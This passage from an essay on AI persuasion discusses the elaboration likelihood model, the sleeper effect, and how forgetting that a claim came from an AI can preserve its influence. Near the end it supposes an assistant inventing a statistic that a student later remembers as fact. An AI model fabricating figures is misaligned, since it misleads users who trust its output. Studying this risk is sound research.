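Little evidence so far suggests that steering a conversation makes much difference. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had 200 Hebrew speakers either discuss five policy questions on Telegram with a person or a GPT-4 bot, or read short paragraphs about them from one or the other. Participants knew whether they were dealing with a person or a bot. In all four groups, they changed between 18% and 24% of their answers. With only 50 people in each group, and different arguments in each, the study could have missed moderate differences.

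A better comparison would pair each user with a second person who reads the finished transcript. Both would see the same words, but only the user would have influenced the conversation. If both people's beliefs changed by the same amount at first and the user's change lasted longer, taking part must have contributed something beyond the arguments. Asking both to list their thoughts would help show whether the difference came from extra elaboration.

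The elaboration likelihood model can describe how a person processes each reply, but it needs to be extended to explain how that processing shapes the next reply. The same gap exists for canvassers, who also respond to what voters say. But people normally use assistants through conversation, so a theory of incidental persuasion can't treat conversation as a special case.

### If people forget that an AI said it

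Beliefs about a source can also lose their influence over time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers a propaganda film and found that some of its effects were larger after nine weeks than after five days. They called this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people first discount a message because they distrust its source, but later remember the message without connecting it to that source.

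The prediction for AI depends on how the label affected people at first. Suppose an assistant's arguments alone would change a belief by 10 points, half of that change would remain after a month, and by then people no longer connect the arguments with an AI.

| Invented example | Immediate effect | Effect after a month | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI label makes no difference | 10 points | 5 points | 50% |
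| The AI label makes people distrust the arguments | 4 points | 5 points | 125% |
| The AI label makes people trust the arguments more | 12 points | 5 points | 42% |

All three groups end at the same point, but retention differs greatly between them even if they thought about the arguments equally hard, so inferring elaboration from retention alone would mislead a researcher. The results of Gallegos and colleagues and Boissin and colleagues suggest that the first row applies, while those of Ballot and colleagues suggest that the second may apply to some subjects. Users who rely on the machine heuristic would belong in the third row, where forgetting the source makes the effect fade faster.

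A true sleeper effect, in which persuasion increases over time, has been hard to reproduce. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín concluded that it is most likely when both the arguments and the reason for distrust have a strong initial impact, and when people learn the reason after the message. The effect was also stronger among people who were more able or motivated to think about the message. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, because those people should remember the arguments best.

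A sleeper effect is less likely in ordinary use because people normally know from the start that they are talking to an AI. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, knowing early how credible a source is shapes how people understand what it tells them. If they find out later, they store the knowledge separately, and its connection with the message weakens. Someone who distrusts an assistant from the beginning may also think of objections while reading, and can remember them after forgetting where the claim came from.

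An early warning may not protect people completely, though. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021), Grady, Ditto and Loftus studied warnings on false political headlines. Belief in the headlines rose over the next two weeks even when the warning came before the headline, but it rose less than when the two appeared together.

The greater risk is probably a correction that arrives late. The student might accept the claim that demand for counselling has risen by 40%, learn the next day that the assistant often invents such figures, and a month later remember the figure but not the correction. Repetition could add to the problem. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes a theory in which people who have forgotten where they first met a statement take its familiarity as a sign that it came from a more credible source. If the student saw the 40% figure again on a friend's social media page,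 it might seem like independent confirmation, even if the friend had got it from the same assistant.
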